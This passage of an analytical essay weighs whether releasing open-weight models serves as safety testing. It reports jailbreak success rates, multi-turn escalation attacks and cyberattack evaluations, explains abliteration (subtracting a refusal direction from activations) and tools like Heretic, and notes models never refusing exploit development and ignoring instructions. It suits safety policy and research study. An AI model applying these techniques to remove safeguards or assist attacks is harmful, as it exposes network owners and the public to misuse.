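| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 (weights due by 27 July) | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 (weights two weeks later) | 17 September 2026 | 34 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

Only the Kimi K3 results came out before the weights were due. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. If that rate is right, someone with a private copy would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten more attempts (1 − 0.9^10). A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, had four days to act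 on these results before its deadline for publishing the weights, but it is not known whether the company changed anything.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a weakness that an ordinary refusal test would miss. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without saying the purpose was malicious. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so these findings were new to users.

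CAISI did not need Z.ai's help for this work because it downloaded the weights and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of hosted American models, it needed versions with the guardrails switched off, which only their developers could provide. However, CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

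CAISI's results also serve a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to declare that "American AI dominates". This political use doesn't make the measurements wrong, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which made it harder to select unflattering ones. Its benchmarks put the model eight months behind the leading American models, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

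Companies also test models after release. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) used software from their employer, Cisco, to attack eight open-weight models that had been public for three to 16 months. Some attacks used a single message, while others began with harmless messages and gradually moved towards a forbidden request.

| Model | Successful attacks with one message | Successful attacks over several messages |
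|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 17% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 13% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 80% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 7% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15% | 26% |

Phi-4 failed twice as often as Gemma in longer conversations, though a test with single messages would have made it look safer. Gemma's low failure rate may partly reflect its size, since a model with one billion parameters may be unable to write what an attacker wants. An AI model judged the answers, and Chang and colleagues warn that it may have misjudged some. They tested no hosted models, so their results don't show that open-weight models are easier to attack than hosted ones. Cisco sells the kind of protection the paper recommends.

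Outside testers keep finding faults for months after a model's weights are published. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3 that the security firm Irregular published about two months after the weights came out. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which could affect ordinary users as well as attackers' targets.

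### Whether anyone tells the developer

An ordinary user who finds a fault in an AI product needs somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting channels at 264 companies that sell AI products and found none at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned faults specific to AI.

Many of the existing channels are meant for conventional security flaws. Policies accepted reports of prompt injection 71% of the time, harmful outputs 45% and jailbreaks 27%. Companies have an understandable reason to exclude jailbreaks from paid programmes, since new ones are easy to produce and hard to fix permanently. But most of the 320 public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned harmful content, which companies often don't ask people to report.

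Model developers were more likely than other AI companies to state which reports they accept, but the study does not separate open-weight developers from the rest. Some open-weight developers leave much of the responsibility for safety to others. Chang and colleagues quote Meta's view that companies building on Llama are "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral's warning that its model has no moderation mechanisms. A developer that takes this view may not consider itself responsible for fixing a jailbreak.

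It is also unclear how much people use these channels. Open-weight developers don't seem to publish how many safety reports they receive or what they do with them. The 2024 DEF CON event attracted 200 reports about OLMo, but it offered prizes and had judges on site.

People who want models without refusals seem to be better served. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) describes the Hugging Face account mradermacher, which takes public requests to repackage models so that they run on ordinary computers. The account has about 3,000 discussions, and about 80% of its output is models whose refusals someone has removed.

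### Whether the next version is better

Developers sometimes respond to users' reports, as the Apertus team did when it began testing for repetitive text. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was substantially safer than its April predecessor in Concordia AI's tests, though it isn't clear that reports from outsiders led to the improvement.

Newer versions are not always safer. In CAISI's 2025 tests, R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, ahead of both the original R1 and the newer V3.1. A user who switched from R1-0528 to V3.1 to be safer would have become easier to attack. CAISI published these results after DeepSeek released V3.1, so DeepSeek could not have acted on the published results before the release.

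Resistance to hijacking has improved in at least one Chinese model. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 in 2026 worked. When software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as hosted American ones. CAISI had publicised the weakness in DeepSeek's models nine months earlier. Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, may have learned from that, or it may equally have improved the model for its own reasons, since businesses don't want agents that strangers can control.

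Z.ai had a clearer opportunity with GLM-5.3 to fix a reported fault. Four weeks before Z.ai launched the model, and six weeks before it published the weights, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to develop attacks. eWeek reports that the two models share a base and differ only in later training, when developers usually teach a model to refuse.

Z.ai's two-week delay for safety work did not produce strong safeguards. A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their guardrails on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They also did not repeat CAISI's test, so their figures don't show whether GLM-5.3 was better or worse than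 GLM-5.2. But the figures are good evidence that GLM-5.3's refusals would have done little to stop anyone hoping to misuse it.

### Whether users switch

A corrected open-weight model helps only the people who download it, and nobody knows how long they usually take to do so. Many people don't use the developer's own version. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of Hugging Face downloads went to models fine-tuned from another model, 16% to models with further general training, and 4% to compressed versions. Some of these may come from the original developer, but a fix reaches users of the others only if whoever modified the model rebuilds it from the corrected one. About 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified two or more times, so several people may have to rebuild their versions in turn before a fix reaches those users.

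Developers may also choose the version that is easiest to install over the newest one. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend models with their refusals removed. Nearly a third rely on a family called Dolphin, mainly because Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, offers it by default. If developers of ordinary programs choose models the same way, a corrected model will do little good until such tools offer it.

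Scientific papers offer weak evidence that older models remain in use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that Meta's Llama models still appeared in 41% of papers from the first half of 2026 that used several model families, down from 59% in 2024. The evidence is weak because papers take months to appear and a family can include new versions as well as old ones.

Download counts are a poor substitute for data on use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that automated systems inflate the counts by downloading the same model repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and use it for years. The report also finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other available measures of use. Download counts are therefore more useful for comparing models' popularity than for telling when people stop using one.

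### Copies without refusals

People can remove a model's refusals much faster than a developer can improve them. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. According to Transformer, hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone have appeared since its release.

Removing refusals used to require some knowledge of how models work internally. Heretic, a free program released in late 2025, does it with a single command. People published about 89 original safeguard-removed models a month before Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after its release. Those four and a half months account for roughly 44% of all the originals in the 26-month count.

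Deleting one copy of a model rarely removes it, because other accounts and sites often carry copies of the same original. But three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, so Hugging Face could reduce the supply considerably by acting against a few large distributors. One of them, Triangle104, had posted 936 copies and has since disappeared from the site, along with its models.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, found 11,598 models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, downloaded an average of 15,461 times each. 10a Labs counted 3,471 for a later period. The counts probably differ partly because 10a Labs counts repackaged copies separately.

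Multiplying the two figures gives about 179 million downloads, spread unevenly across models. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten together had at least 25 million, or one download in seven. For the reasons *The ATOM Report* gives, there could be far fewer users than downloads. Many of those users had lawful purposes, such as writing erotic fiction or testing the security of their own systems.

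### Misuse of open-weight and hosted models

Image generators have the best-documented record of serious misuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. The images themselves are harmful, so investigators can identify the misuse without knowing who made them or why.

Misuse of language models is harder to trace. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 programs it found (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 1,232 could be used for good or bad ends. These figures don't measure how many victims there were or whether the programs worked well.

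*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Z.ai's model of the same name built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 by Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access. But the article also cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

Lambert considers this a reason to doubt calls for banning open models. It is evidence against the most alarming predictions, which implied that serious attacks would follow quickly. But victims can take much longer than a month to notice an intrusion. An attacker who runs a model on a private machine also leaves no record with any provider, so even a thorough investigation may not reveal which model, if any, the attacker used.

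Grok's sexualised images of real people are one case of serious misuse of a hosted model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported another, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service and banned the accounts.

The number of reported cases can't show whether criminals misuse hosted models more than open-weight ones, because it isn't known how often investigators identify the model used in each kind of attack. Suppose criminals carried out 100 attacks with each kind of model, and investigators identified the model in 30 of the attacks with hosted models but only three of those with open-weight ones. The public record would then contain ten times as many cases involving hosted models, even though criminals had used both kinds equally often.

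### Research that needed the weights

Much of what researchers know about how easily a model's refusals can be removed depends on access to its inner workings. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless requests through open-weight models and recorded the models' internal activity as long lists of numbers. They averaged the activity for each group of requests, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a direction, r, that marks the difference between requests the model refuses and requests it answers.

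Let x be the model's internal activity at some point, and r a unit vector along the refusal direction. Replacing x with x − (x·r)r removes the part of x along r and leaves the rest unchanged. With that part removed, the models largely stopped refusing, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless requests. Nobody could have done this experiment through an ordinary API, which returns only the model's answers.

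The discovery showed developers that refusal training could be easy to undo, and gave researchers a reason to look for deeper defences. But others have used the same technique, now known as abliteration, to remove refusals on a large scale, and 10a Labs lists it among the main ways people do so.

Studies of defences also need access to weights. TamperBench compared modifications of 21 models, and other researchers measured how the safety gap grows with a model's size. Neither would have been possible if every developer had offered only an API. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the leading ones.

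Open-weight models are now common across science. Dunivin identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models in their research. About 72% of those from the first half of 2026 used at least one open-weight model family. The share was 44% among papers that used a single family and 87% among those that used several.

Few of these papers are likely to be about safety, and many could have used a hosted model. Dunivin attributes the recent growth mainly to the arrival of good Chinese models and warns against reading it as a commitment to open science.

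### Testing or exposure

Even without published weights, testers would probably have found most of the faults that CAISI and Cisco did. Chang and colleagues sent prompts and read the answers, which they could have done with a hosted model. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be published. Publishing the weights did give outsiders independence, since Z.ai could not refuse CAISI access to GLM-5.2 or change the model during the tests. It also allowed research on the models' internals, which prompting can't replace.

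Open release therefore works as testing, but mainly benefits later models. Attackers can exploit a newly discovered weakness in the published model immediately, while a fix may never reach most copies. This risk may be small compared with what researchers learn from a weak model, such as the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. If a model can attack a company's network by itself, a period of hosted testing before release would reveal many of the same faults while the developer could still act on them.

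This judgement is provisional because nobody seems to collect, or at least publish, the data that would test it:

- how many safety reports each open-weight developer receives, how many faults it fixes and how long the fixes take;
- how many people still run each version of a model, including modified copies;
- how often people use safeguard-removed versions, and for what;
- how often investigators of an attack can establish which model the attacker used.

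Companies that host open-weight models for others know how many requests each version handles, and they could publish monthly totals at little cost. These totals would show how quickly paying customers move to a corrected version, but not which versions people run on their own machines.
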